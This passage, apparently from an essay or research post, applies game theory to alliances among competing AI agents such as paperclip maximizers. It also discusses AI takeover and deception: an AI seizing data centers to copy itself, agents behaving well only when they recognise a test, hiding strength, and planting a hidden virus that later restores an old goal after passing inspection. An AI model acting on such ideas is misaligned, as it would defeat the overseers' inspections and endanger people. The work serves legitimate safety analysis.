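An alliance of the weaker two is now worthwhile, but each does better still by joining the leader, even though allies divide the spoils in proportion to their strength. The leader's partner gets a smaller share but is much more likely to win. The leader would agree to either alliance, because it can expect 53 percent of the spoils with a partner and only 39 percent if the other two unite against it. Gamson's conclusion therefore requires both that allies share proportionally and that the larger side is nearly certain to win, even when its margin is only 5 to 4.

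Bandwagoning can also reinforce itself when strength comes mainly from having allies, because the side that is already ahead is the most attractive one to join. In the model from *Alliance Formation and Coercion in Networks* (Hiller, 2011), each pair of agents produces something worth 1. Allies share it equally, but between enemies, the one with more allies gets the larger part. Either all agents end up as allies, or they divide into hostile groups of different sizes, and members of larger groups profit at the expense of smaller ones.

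According to Chicago Policy Review's *How Should We Understand Alliance Formation in a Multilateral World?*, traditional two-party models may treat a state's alliance with a stronger power as a trade in which the weaker party gains security and gives up some control over its own policy. A pencil maximizer would care about losing control only if it meant fewer pencils, so it would compare the number it could expect under the leader's control with the number it could expect from resisting.

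### Who pays to restrain the leader

Even when all the weaker agents want the leader stopped, they face a free-rider problem, because each would rather the others did the fighting. Suppose a leader of strength 40 faces ten rivals of strength 6, so that seven rivals together can stop it. Each rival has 6 units of resources, uses up 2 if it fights, and loses all 6 if nobody stops the leader. If exactly seven fight, they keep 4 units each, while the other three keep 6, so every rival would prefer to be one of the three. This outcome is still an equilibrium, because if any of the seven quit, the leader would win. But a rival that expects fewer than six others to fight has no reason to join them, so an outcome in which nobody resists is also an equilibrium.

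The coalition of agents with 22, 16 and 14 units has less of this problem, because it fails if any member stays out. A larger group of weak rivals may have more combined strength but be less likely to use it. Still, the three-agent coalition has a margin of only 4 units. If the agent with 22 units holds back 5 for later, the coalition has 47 and loses to the strongest agent, which has 48.

The economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser applied this reasoning to military alliances in the 1960s. *Coalitional Colonel Blotto Games with application to the economics of alliances* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2008) describes the literature that followed as generally treating defense as a public good, which benefits every ally no matter who pays for it. Olson concluded that larger members bear a disproportionate share of the cost. The biggest of the weaker agents, which has the most to lose, may have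 to make up for what the others don't contribute or let the alliance fail.

Allies also have to divide the winnings among themselves after they win. Konrad and Kovenock (2009), in *The alliance formation puzzle and capacity constraints*, consider it a puzzle that alliances exist when these two problems seem to make them a bad idea. They argue that limited budgets can make an alliance worthwhile, provided the limits are neither very tight nor very loose. The reason seems to be that agents with tiny budgets can't threaten the leader even together, while agents with ample budgets can compete alone.

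Some agents that would benefit most from an ally may turn one down to seem strong. Konrad and Morath (2018) study two players who must decide whether to ally before a conflict without knowing each other's strength. If nobody drew conclusions from these decisions, strong players would stand alone. But once refusing an alliance looks like a sign of strength, weak players may refuse too.

### Helping an ally, or passing the danger on

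Much of this changes if the leader has to fight on several fronts. Such conflicts can be modeled as Colonel Blotto games, which date back to 1921. Two sides divide limited forces among several battlefields, and the side that sends more to a battlefield wins it. In a simplified version, where each side has to stay within its budget only on average, a side with forces X facing a stronger side with forces Y can expect to win X/(2Y) of the total value.

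Kovenock and Roberson introduced the coalitional version, in which two players each fight a common opponent over separate prizes. Neither cares what happens to the other, so the alliance is not a public good. Either may transfer forces to the other before the opponent divides its own.

Suppose agents with strengths of 90 and 10 face a leader with 100, and each competes with the leader for a separate prize worth 100. The leader does best by sending 70 units against the stronger agent and 30 against the weaker one. The agents' expected winnings are then about 61 and 17. Now suppose the stronger agent gives the weaker one 10 units, so that they have 80 and 20. The weaker agent is now harder to beat, so the leader moves 10 more units against it, leaving 60 against the stronger agent. The agents' expected winnings rise to 62.5 and 25, so the transfer benefits the stronger agent as well as the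 weaker one.

This works only because the leader sees the gift and reacts. If the leader had left its forces where they were, the stronger agent's expected return would have dropped from 61 to 56. Kovenock and Roberson suggest the model may help explain American aid to the Soviet Union under the Lend-Lease Act, worth $9–11 billion over four years, which the United States apparently gave without expecting repayment. The aid strengthened the Soviet front, which kept German forces away from the other front.

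Paarporn and Marden report that such gifts of forces can benefit both allies in a range of cases, but not in all. *Inefficient Alliance Formation in Coalitional Blotto Games* (2024) considers allies that lose part of what they send. In the example, if a quarter of the 10 units is lost on the way, the giver ends up slightly worse off than if it had kept them. But *Battlefield Transfers in Coalitional Blotto Games* (2023) shows that if the players can trade battlefields as well as forces, some deal benefits both in almost every case.

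In the same model, a weaker agent can also be tempted to do the opposite. Paarporn and Marden describe cases where a player gains by surrendering part of its prize, though it never gains by simply throwing away part of its forces. Suppose a leader of strength 40 disputes a prize worth 100 with an agent of strength 10, and another worth 360 with an agent of strength 25. It sends 10 units against the first and 30 against the second, and the two agents can expect 50 and 150. If the first agent hands over 43.75 of its prize at once, the rest is no longer worth attacking, so the leader sends all 40 units against the second agent. The first safely keeps 56.25, and the second can now expect only 112.5.

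An agent can appease the leader at a neighbor's expense without any agreement, and the neighbor has no say. A gift to an ally requires the ally's consent and works only if little is lost in the transfer. This makes such appeasement a serious alternative to balancing, particularly for a small agent whose holdings the leader doesn't need very much.

### How often states have balanced

*Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth et al., 2007) found no general tendency toward balance in eight case studies from beyond modern Europe. They cover more than 2,000 years of international politics, including the Assyrian empire, the rise of Rome and the states of ancient China. In China, the state of Qin conquered its six main rivals one after another and had unified the country by 221 BC. Modern European history, by contrast, seems to support the idea that states balance. Coalitions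 formed against Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler, and none of these rulers kept control of the continent.

Wohlforth and colleagues trace many of these failures to problems like the ones above. Threatened states left the fighting to others, disagreed or were unsure about who the main threat was, and were slow to copy the reforms that had made the leader strong. Administrative problems, rather than a coalition, often limited a rising power, which had trouble governing the lands it had conquered and drawing strength from them.

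Counting coalitions can understate balancing, because a leading state may never attack if it expects a coalition to form against it, and historical records rarely show this restraint. Even so, the many successful conquests are hard to reconcile with the claim that weaker states reliably unite in time.

The leader's aims also seem to matter. Jack Levy and William Thompson, in *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), compared alliances over five centuries and found that European states often united against the strongest land power on their continent but much less often against the leading naval power. They argue that sea powers wanted access to markets more than the territory of other great powers. Wohlforth's cases show that a threat of conquest isn't enough to produce a successful coalition, and Levy and Thompson's suggest that without such a threat, a coalition often won't form at all.

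### What carries over to AI agents

In that respect, paperclip maximizers resemble the most aggressive land powers. States often delay balancing against a stronger neighbor because they hope its aims are limited. Rivals that know the leader wants unlimited clips can't have that hope, so they should be readier to balance than states are. If nobody can verify the leader's goals, its rivals may still wait in the hope that those goals are limited.

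The arithmetic of who needs whom and the free-rider problem don't depend on the agents being states. But the arithmetic assumes that strengths add up. Two armies of 20,000 can roughly match one of 40,000, but two AI systems that each fail to find a flaw in the leader's defenses may also fail together. If the leader's advantage comes from better methods, a coalition with more total computing power could still lose.

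Geography and the difficulty of governing conquered territory protected weaker states, but may not protect weaker AI agents. Qin needed years to march on each rival, and conquerors had to govern people who resented them. An AI that seizes a data center might be able to run copies of itself there almost immediately. Each victory would then strengthen it sooner, making it more dangerous for the remaining agents to let another one fall first. In the example of the two prizes, the small agent did well by giving the leader resources to attack someone else, but only because the game ended there. If the leader can use what it wins to attack again, the 56.25 units are safe for just one round.

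## Would the allies turn on one another?

An alliance of the weaker agents can break up before it beats the leader, if the leader rewards a member for leaving, or afterwards, if the winners fight over what they have taken. These two dangers partly cancel out, because an agent that fears betrayal has a reason to distrust the leader's offers too.

### Every division invites a better offer

Suppose three agents dispute 100 units of steel, and any two of them can take all of it from the third. No division is then safe from a breakaway group, so the core is empty. If the three shares are *a*, *b* and *c*, the proof takes three lines:

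1. No pair can gain by breaking away only if every pair already has at least 100 units: *a* + *b* ≥ 100, *b* + *c* ≥ 100 and *a* + *c* ≥ 100.
2. Adding these up gives 2(*a* + *b* + *c*) ≥ 300, so the three shares must total at least 150.
3. There are only 100 units, so no division meets all three conditions.

Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, interprets an empty core as strong instability. If A and B agree to take 50 units each, C can offer B 60 and keep 40. A now has nothing, so it can offer C 50, and so on. The proof shows that no division would end the bidding for good, but it doesn't determine who ends up with the steel.

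A leader has an advantage in this bidding if it needs fewer partners than its opponents do, as agent 48 does against agents 22, 16 and 14. However those three divide the 100 units, at least one gets no more than a third, so the leader can win that agent over by offering it 34 and keep 66. The other two could win their ally back by offering it 50 and taking 25 each. But giving one member more leaves less for the others, so the leader could then win over one of those two with 26.

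A slightly stronger leader could do much better. *Links Are Not Enough* (2026), which is about agreements among countries, restates a classical result about the core, the set of divisions that no coalition can upset. The core is empty unless some players belong to every winning coalition, and then those players get everything. The leader with 48 isn't such a player, because the others can win without it. With strengths of 50, 20, 16 and 14, however, the other three can only tie, so every winning coalition includes the leader. If any other agent held some steel, the leader and a third agent could take it and share it. The only division in the core therefore gives the leader all 100 units, even though it still can't win alone.

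Che and Spier (2008), in *Exploiting Plaintiffs Through Settlement*, study the same tactic in court, where one defendant faces many plaintiffs. Suppose two people each have a claim worth 10 against a firm, and a lawsuit costs 12 whether one or both of them sue. Together they would clear 8, or 4 each, but either would lose 2 by suing alone. The firm offers one of them slightly more than 4. That person accepts, the other drops the claim, and the firm is rid of claims worth 20 for little more than 4. Che and Spier find that plaintiffs do even worse when there are more of them, and when they make the offers themselves.

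The leader may be able to break up the alliance without giving its members anything. *Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2009) analyzes divide-and-conquer tactics partly through the stag hunt, a game in which hunters catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. A hunter who doubts that the others will cooperate goes after a hare. Three agents that can beat the leader only by working together are in the same position, so a believable rumor that one of them has made a deal with the leader might be enough to split them.

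All of these deals depend on the agent that betrays its allies keeping what it was given. But once the alliance has collapsed, nothing stops a leader with 48 units of strength from taking the 34 units of steel back.

### Who is left at the end

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models politics in places where nothing enforces promises. Each agent has a fixed amount of power, and a group's power is the sum of its members' power. A subgroup with more than half of its group's power can permanently eliminate everyone else in the group, though the model also allows higher thresholds. The remaining agents share the prize, for instance in proportion to their power.

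What matters to an agent is therefore who will be left at the end, rather than who wins the first fight. A coalition is self-enforcing if it contains no smaller coalition that is both winning within it and self-enforcing itself. This may sound circular, but each check involves only smaller groups, so the answer can be built up by induction:

1. A single agent is self-enforcing, because there is nobody to expel.
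2. A pair isn't self-enforcing unless its members are exactly equal. Otherwise the stronger one has more than half the power and expels the other.
3. In a group of three unequal agents, one may have more than half the power, in which case it expels the others. If none does, only a pair could win, and no pair would last, so all three stay together.
4. Larger groups are checked in the same way, using the answers for the smaller ones.

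The final ruling coalition is the one with the least total power among the self-enforcing coalitions that can beat all the other agents. It forms because its members get the largest shares. If no such coalition exists, nobody is eliminated. The outcome is unique as long as no two coalitions have exactly the same power. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin also describe a bargaining game in which agents propose coalitions and vote with their power. They prove that this game leads to the final coalition after at most one round of eliminations.

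Suppose agents 3, 4 and 5 have 3, 4 and 5 units of power. Agents 3 and 4 together have 7 of the 12 units and could expel agent 5. But agent 4 would then have 4 of the remaining 7 units and could expel agent 3, so agent 3 refuses. Agents 3 and 4 each refuse to join agent 5 for the same reason, so all three stay.

Adding an agent with a power of 10 brings the total to 22. This example comes from the paper, and the possible coalitions are as follows.

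| Coalition | Combined power | Can it beat the rest? | What would happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of agents 3, 4 and 5 | 7 to 9 | No | |
| Agent 10 and one other | 13 to 15 | Yes | Agent 10 expels its partner |
| Agent 10 and two others | 17 to 19 | Yes | Agent 10 expels both |
| Agents 3, 4 and 5 | 12 | Yes | They stay together |

The three weaker agents eliminate the strongest, which has a power of 10. None of them will join it, because it would expel them afterwards, and each is safe with the other two because they restrain one another. If the strongest agent had a power of 13, it would have 13 of 25 units and eliminate everyone else by itself. At exactly 12, neither side would have a majority and the weaker agents still wouldn't join the strongest, so all four would stay.

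The agents with 48, 22, 16 and 14 units of power follow the same pattern. In this model, even an offer of half the prize from the leader is worthless, because the leader would have far more power than its partner and could expel it. The three weaker agents together have 52 units, enough to eliminate the leader, and they can unite safely because none of them has more than half of that total.

But suppose the strengths are 48, 30, 12 and 10. The weaker three again have 52 units together, but agent 30 has more than half of that and would expel the other two after the victory. Agents 12 and 10 therefore won't join it. They won't join the leader either, so nobody attacks anyone and the leader survives. The weaker agents can use their combined strength only if none of them can dominate the others, so being vulnerable to one another can make their alliance against the leader credible.

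Nearly equal power alone doesn't make allies safe from one another, because adding even one agent can change who is safe. If four agents have almost the same power, any three of them can drop the fourth and be safe together. With many nearly equal agents and majority rule, the final coalition can only have 1, 3, 7, 15 members and so on. A group of seven is stable because any smaller majority would have four, five or six members and would shrink further.

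### How the leader might respond

A leader facing elimination could try to make itself less dangerous. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), who review research on power sharing under authoritarian rule, argue that a ruler who only hands out spoils hasn't shared power. The ruler must also shift some power to the challenger, so that breaking the deal would hurt the ruler. Even where institutions are weak, such deals can last if the challenger has the means to use force.

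In the example, the leader could transfer 17 of its 48 units of strength to agent 14, giving each 31. Neither could then expel the other, and together they would beat agents 22 and 16. The leader would keep half the prize instead of losing everything. However, whichever of the two first grew a little stronger could eliminate the other.

Alternatively, the leader could destroy some of its own strength. If it fell from 48 to 21, agents 16 and 14 would ally with it against agent 22, because their shares would be slightly larger in a coalition with a total power of 51 than in one with 52. But agent 22 could also disarm, and any agent that disarmed would have to prove that it hadn't hidden weapons or kept the ability to rebuild them.

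### When the alliance stops being safe

The model assumes that every agent knows the others' strength. Suppose agents 3 and 4 suspect that agent 5 really has a power of 8 and would expel them after the three beat agent 10. Assume also that if they refuse to fight, all four agents share the prize in proportion to their power. Agent 3 would get 25 percent of the prize from an honest alliance and 14 percent from a standoff, or 12 percent if agent 5 is hiding its strength. A risk-neutral agent would therefore join unless it thought the chance of deception was about 49 percent or more. Paperclip maximizers with linear goals would join despite strong suspicion, which also gives agent 5 a good chance of getting away with the deception.

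Growth is harder to cope with. If agent 5 gains 10 percent in strength each month while its two allies stand still, after four months it has more than 7.3 units against their combined 7. They could attack it in the third month, when they are still slightly stronger, but agent 4 would then expel agent 3. Agent 3 loses whether or not they attack, so if it foresees this, it will see no lasting gain in helping to defeat the leader. An alliance against a fast-growing leader might need members that grow at similar rates.

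Elimination also costs nothing in the model, but adding costs doesn't always make an alliance safer. Suppose agents 3, 4 and 5 win a prize of 120 units, so their shares are 30, 40 and 50. Expelling agent 3 costs 20 units and expelling agent 4 costs 60, because stronger agents are harder to remove. Agents 4 and 5 can now profit by spending 20 units to take agent 3's 30. Agent 5 would not expel agent 4 afterwards, because that would cost 60 units and gain only about 44. Without these costs, agent 5 would expel agent 4 next, so agent 4 would not help expel agent 3. If agent 3 foresees its expulsion, it stays out of the alliance, and its two allies then have a combined strength of only 9 against the leader's 10.

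Binding promises could also help either the allies or the leader. If the allies could bind themselves not to attack one another, through code or by merging their goals, they wouldn't need to be mutually vulnerable. But if the leader could bind itself too, its offer to agent 14 would become credible, and the bidding would start again. In this model, the lack of enforcement therefore protects the alliance from bribery, although it also makes the allies dangerous to one another.

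Human allies often fight each other after a victory. *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2015) found in an experiment that allies who had defeated a common enemy were more likely to fight each other if sharing peacefully would give them unequal amounts. Players anticipated this, which made the alliance less effective against the enemy. Letting them declare that they wouldn't attack each other didn't make peace more likely, as one would expect when breaking a promise carries no penalty. *Brothers in Arms*, also by Ke, Konrad and Morath, found that allies left much less of the fighting to their partners than standard theory predicts, but this apparent solidarity could disappear as soon as the enemy was gone. Paperclip maximizers wouldn't have that solidarity, so the human results may understate how early they would start planning for the fight among themselves.

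Betrayal is common among dictators but not universal. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, cite Milan Svolik's estimate that coups, which they treat as a threat from inside a regime, removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. But they also report an argument that "winner-take-all" misdescribes many such regimes, where factions unable to defeat one another typically share power. In the 2008 model, too, a coalition lasts when no smaller group could both take over and survive.

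### Can a reputation hold allies together?

If the same agents meet repeatedly to divide new resources, a traitor can lose out in later rounds. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2019) shows that the prospect of such losses can keep a group together even when each round, taken alone, has an empty core.

Suppose three agents receive 90 units of steel every month, any two of them could seize all of it, and they have agreed to take 30 each. A and B are tempted to seize it and take 45 each. The agents can deter this by agreeing in advance that after such a theft, B and C will share all the steel from the next month on and A will get nothing. A would gain 15 units once and then lose 30 every month, so it will refuse to join if it cares enough about the future. B goes unpunished because the theft requires both of them, so deterring A is enough to prevent it. Ali and Liu call the punished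 agent a scapegoat. B and C have no reason to end the punishment, since each gets 45 units a month instead of 30 while it lasts. If A bribes B to let it back in, B becomes the next scapegoat.

With patient agents, this can sustain almost any division that gives each agent more than it could guarantee itself alone. Agranov, Cotton and Tergiman (2019), in *Persistence of Power*, likewise prove that exclusion from future coalitions is a credible threat when players care enough about later rounds. Such threats can even restrain an indispensable agent. In one of Ali and Liu's examples, a firm and either of two suppliers can produce a surplus of 10 per round. If there is only one round, the firm keeps all 10 because it can play the suppliers off against each other. If the game repeats, the three can sustain a division of 4 for the firm and 3 for each supplier. If the firm and one supplier exclude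 the other and the firm takes at least 4, the firm gets everything from then on, leaving both suppliers with nothing.

Suppose the current round counts for a third of a supplier's total payoff and all later rounds together count for two-thirds. A supplier that joins the firm against the other supplier could get at most 6 now and nothing later. That is a weighted average of 2 per round, less than the 3 it already gets. If the firm accepts less than 4, the others ignore the deal and the firm loses money.

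This scheme fails if the firm can pay in secret. The firm can give one supplier all 10 units in the current round, worth an average of 3.3 per round to that supplier, and then keep all 10 in every later round, for an average of 6.7. Both do better than under the agreement. The excluded supplier can see that the other two made a deal but not who paid whom, so it can't tell which one to punish. Ali and Liu prove that when a group can make secret payments, any stable scheme must give the group at least as much as it could secure by acting as a single agent. In the steel example, each of the three pairs would then need 90 units, which is impossible for the same reason that the core is empty. A leader that can secretly transfer computing power or access to a weaker agent could undermine an alliance that would survive open bribery.

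Agents that want exactly the same thing, such as copies of a red-clip agent, are also immune to scapegoating, because no punishment can hurt one without hurting the others. A coalition of such copies could therefore betray its other allies without the risk of being split up.

*Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) points out that repeated-game models in general predict little when players are patient, because so many outcomes are possible. The threats that sustain equal shares in the steel example could also sustain a division in which two of the three agents take nearly everything. Repetition can keep unequal allies together, but it doesn't determine which agreement they choose.

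Repetition also requires the agents to survive from one round to the next. Ali and Liu assume that the same players return each time and that past results don't change what they can do. A paperclip maximizer that can destroy a rival and use its factories breaks both assumptions. If other agents survive, they can still agree to punish the attacker, though they may learn little from the attack if they already knew the attacker's goal. If only two agents are left and one destroys the other, no one remains to punish it.

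## Can AI agents bind themselves to an alliance?

Allies who cannot make binding promises each have to consider what the others will want to do after the victory. Human allies have always had this problem because people cannot inspect each other's intentions. AI agents might avoid it, because one program can read another's code, run a copy of it or examine its goal. An agent might even rewrite itself so that it no longer wants to break its word.

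### Promises written in code

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) analyzes games in which players submit programs instead of choosing moves, and each program can read the others before it acts. In the earlier example, two clip-makers both arm and end up with 1 million clips each, although they would have had 3 million each if both had built factories. Each could instead submit a program that builds if the other program is identical to it and arms otherwise.

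Two copies of the program find that they match, and both build. An agent that submits anything else faces an armed rival and gets at most 1 million clips instead of 3 million, so neither agent gains by switching programs. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium, and it needs no repetition, reputation or outside enforcer.

With more players, the shared program contains a role for each of them and a punishment for anyone whose program differs. Tennenholtz proved that this can sustain any outcome that gives every player at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. Many deals qualify, including lopsided ones. For example, if one clip-maker builds every time and the other builds only 60 percent of the time, the first averages 1.8 million clips and the second 3.4 million. The first would still accept, because refusing would leave it with 1 million.

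However, the punishment is aimed at an agent that deviates alone. If three agents are sharing steel that any two could seize, A won't submit a different program alone, because B and C would take everything. But A and B could together submit a program that splits the steel between them, and C couldn't stop them even after reading it. Readable code makes promises believable, but the core is still empty, because some pair could always gain by changing the split.

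Exact matching is also fragile. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld told Filan (2026) in *49*, an episode of an AI safety podcast, that one extra space would break the match. Writing "if the programs differ, arm; otherwise, build" would also break it, even though it means the same thing. Rivals would have to agree on every character in advance. Looser tests of the text can be cheated. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which programs searched each other for particular words, and the winner apparently contained the right words but defected anyway.

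*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program, FairBot, that tests what its opponent does rather than how its opponent's code is written. FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. This looks circular when FairBot meets a copy of itself, since each seems to need a proof about the other's proof. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb resolves the problem. Roughly, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement.

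Here the statement is that both programs build. If it were provable, each program would find the proof and build, making the statement true. This implication follows from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem the statement is provable. Both programs therefore find the proof and build.

This works even if the two programs are written in different languages. FairBot never builds while its opponent arms, as long as its proof system proves only true statements. But it misses the chance to exploit an opponent that builds no matter what. PrudentBot, a stricter version, builds only if it can also prove that the opponent would arm against a program that always arms. It cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies but exploits the unconditional builder, which is what a clip-maker would want.

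Proofs may be infeasible if the other agent is a large neural network, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. An agent could instead simulate the other program and copy its move, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld proposes that the program cooperate outright with some small probability and simulate its opponent the rest of the time. If that probability is 5 percent, the chain of simulations ends after 19 steps on average. The last program builds without running a simulation, and every program above it copies that move. A rival that always arms can expect only 1.15 million clips, far less than the 3 million from cooperating.

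An alliance against a common enemy in the same game needs at least three agents, and this method stops working with that many. A program that simulates two others sets off 1.9 new simulations on average, each of which does the same, so the process may never end. The agents also can't tell whom to punish. If A simulates B and sees it arm, B may be a traitor or may be punishing C. Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same stream of random numbers, which lets them stop at the same depth and track who did what. They also prove that without this shared source, simulation can't sustain every deal that Tennenholtz's matching programs can.

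### How much the allies need to see

All this assumes that each agent sees the other's complete code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that get only partial information about each other. It proves that this information is useless if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes. As long as the players don't choose their programs at random, the stable outcomes are then exactly those of the original game, so both clip-makers arm.

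Testing an ally deters betrayal only if the ally can't tell a test from a real opportunity to betray. Otherwise, it can behave perfectly in every test and still betray its allies when the opportunity is real.

Partial information can be enough for cooperation when it reveals something about behavior. Duclaux and colleagues took eight simple programs for the prisoner's dilemma and varied transparency, meaning how much each program learned about its opponent, from 0 percent (nothing) to 100 percent (its exact identity). They also varied how confident a program had to be before it cooperated. When programs required 80 percent confidence and received information about behavior, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at 47 percent transparency. At 48 percent, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population in which successful programs spread ended in full cooperation.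 Programs that required only 50 percent confidence could cooperate at 14 percent transparency, while those that required certainty needed 100 percent.

The sharp jump may occur only in a small set of programs, which the researchers acknowledge are very different from large neural networks. The direction of the effect is still plausible, and it favors bold agents over cautious ones. A risk-neutral paperclip maximizer would accept an ally on weaker evidence than a human government would.

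Readable code can also be deceptive. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write programs for games of this kind, and some of the resulting strategies were cooperative while others were deceptive. An ally must also make sure that the code it reads is the code that will run, and that the code won't change later. A program equilibrium covers only one decision, but a war against a leader might take years, and the agents could rewrite themselves during it.

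### Changing a goal to gain an ally

In a 2020 paper, James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström consider a deeper kind of commitment, in which an agent changes its own goal. A paperclip maximizer normally protects its goal, but they argue that this no longer holds when other powerful agents are watching.

A paperclip maximizer might need a pencil maximizer's help to win 100 units of steel and promise it 40 in return. After the victory, the paperclip maximizer would gain nothing by handing over the 40 units, so the pencil maximizer expects to be cheated and refuses to help. But the paperclip maximizer could first rewrite its goal so that breaking this promise counts as worse than losing 40 units of steel. The pencil maximizer can then safely join, and the paperclip maximizer gets 60 units instead of none, so changing its goal lets it make more paperclips.

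Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström think such a change usually requires three conditions:

1. The agent expects to do better, by the standard of its old goal, if it adopts the new one.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its goal.

If others responded only to behavior, an agent could keep its old goal and just behave as if it had the new one, which is why the first condition looks contradictory. But the pencil maximizer has to decide before the promise comes due, so it needs to see the agent's goal. The first condition will therefore seldom hold without the other two. An agent that quickly becomes far stronger than everyone else doesn't meet the second condition, so it would keep its goal unchanged.

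The ability to change goals also weakens older ways of building trust. A reputation for honesty is valuable partly because it is hard to regain, but an agent that can rewrite itself could cheat once and then become visibly honest. Others would therefore rely less on its concern for its reputation to keep it honest. They would also distrust any agent that could make itself honest but hadn't.

Yet an agent may have good reasons to keep its ability to lie. In one of the paper's examples, an agent must defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids just the surrounding fields if it can't tell. An agent known to be incapable of lying will announce a strong castle, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If the defender loses 100 when the castle is destroyed and 20 when the fields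 are raided, an agent that can't lie loses 50 on average, while one that can lie loses only 20. A weak member of an alliance has the same reason to keep its ability to bluff.

An agent could also change its goals to gain an advantage over rivals. It could make itself care so strongly about getting at least 80 percent of any prize that a rival who saw this would probably settle for the other 20. If both did this, no deal would be possible. An agent could also make itself hate giving in to blackmail, so that nobody would bother to threaten it. But it would have trouble defining blackmail in a way that left it free to bribe an enemy into changing sides, as a leader facing a coalition would want to do.

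### How a changed goal can go wrong

A value merger is the fullest version of this commitment. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström describe a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer that form an alliance by each giving equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. A more dangerous agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless both adopt its goal.

Say that war would leave the allies with 40 million clips and 40 million tacks, while joining the newcomer would produce 120 million tacks and no clips. The allies value each clip or tack at half a point, so war is worth 40 million points and joining is worth 60 million, and both allies give in. The former paperclip maximizer now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. It agreed to each change, and each was an improvement by the goal it had at the time.

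To prevent this, when the paperclip maximizer first added thumbtacks to its goal, it could also have made itself refuse any later change that would be a loss under its original goal. The newcomer's threat would then have failed, though war might have followed. The thumbtack maximizer needs protection too, because it gains little from an ally that could drop thumbtacks from its goal at the next rewrite.

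A dishonest agent could try to get the benefits of a new goal without permanently giving up its old one. It could actually change its goal, pass every inspection, and leave behind a hidden virus that later restores the old goal. The changed agent wouldn't want to go back, so the virus would have to work against its will, and the agent and its allies would share an interest in finding the virus. In the story that opens the paper, a former paperclip maximizer uses considerable resources to search itself for such a virus, because its past self could also have planted false memories. It considers destroying itself to be safe, but decides that the risk is too small to justify it.

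Growth makes this worse. Later in the same story, the agent meets alien superintelligences that fight one another in shifting coalitions. Whenever one of them becomes smarter, its partners realize it will find better ways to betray them, so each agent uses much of what it gains to look trustworthy, whether or not it is. Fast growth can endanger an alliance by giving one ally the power to expel the rest, but it also does damage when the balance of power stays the same, because inspectors have to keep up with the agents they inspect.

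The paper's boldest claim is about extreme competition, in which many agents need the same scarce resources to survive, all have the same technology, the slightest disadvantage is fatal, and the agents don't cooperate to ease the pressure. An agent that gives 51 percent of its goal to treating allies well is a better ally than one that gives 50 percent, so it attracts more help. A third agent has to offer 52 percent to compete, and so on. The survivors devote almost their entire goals to influencing one another and very little to paperclips, and they might all end up with nearly the same goal. Even a tiny weight on paperclips could mean an enormous number of them if the agents controlled a universe.

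This conclusion depends on the assumption that the agents don't cooperate. If they can see one another's goals well enough to reward trustworthiness, they may also be able to agree on a limit. The paper acknowledges this but notes that an agent could cheat by showing its extra devotion to just one neighbor. The paper also describes a case with far more agents than a contest between one leader and three or four weaker rivals. In the smaller contest, the argument supports the more modest prediction that an agent would give up some of its goal to gain an ally it couldn't do without.

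### Agreeing on the same deal

Even agents that can bind themselves perfectly must decide what to bind themselves to. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that intelligence may not solve this problem. Its simplest example is a game in which two friends want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Each would rather hear the composer they like less than go alone. If they choose separately, they may end up at different concerts, because nothing in the game favors one concert over the other.

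Rivals dividing resources are in the same position. In the earlier example, A would win a war over 100 units 60 percent of the time, and the war would do more damage to B. Dividing the units by the odds of winning gives A 60, while sharing the savings from peace equally gives it 70. Both rules are reasonable, and both agents prefer either deal to war. But if A has bound itself to accept no less than 70 and B has bound itself to concede no more than 60, they fight, even though these commitments were meant to secure peace.

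B would do better to accept 30 units than to fight, since it can expect only 15 from the war. But an agent that accepts every offer better than war invites others to offer it barely more than that. Developers, or the training process, might therefore give an agent a standard of fairness that it won't abandon. Agents may also race to commit first, since a rival that sees a firm commitment in time has to adapt to it. The danger of war is greatest when both commit before either sees the other's commitment.

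Differences in beliefs have a similar effect. One agent may be sure that its threat is credible while the other takes it for a bluff, and no rule of reasoning determines which starting belief about a stranger is correct. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects such mismatches to be more common between systems that different developers trained separately. It compares these systems to people from different cultures playing the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers usually fell between 42 and 48 percent among Western students but ranged from 25 to 57 percent across 15 small-scale societies.

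Clever agents could try to agree on a rule for choosing deals. But each rule favors somebody, so they would have to bargain over the rule, and then over how to choose the rule. The organization describes this as incompatibility problems "all the way down". It suggests that human developers might do better by settling on a rule early, while nobody knows whom each rule would favor.

That argument shows that failure is possible, but not that it is likely. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that many advanced agents might reason their way to a rule they all find tolerable. People with different ideas of fairness make deals every day, usually by talking before they commit. Paperclip maximizers care about clips rather than fairness itself, so they would have a strong reason to leave room to adjust their commitments. But each would also gain by being the only one that had left no such room.

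### A fictional alliance

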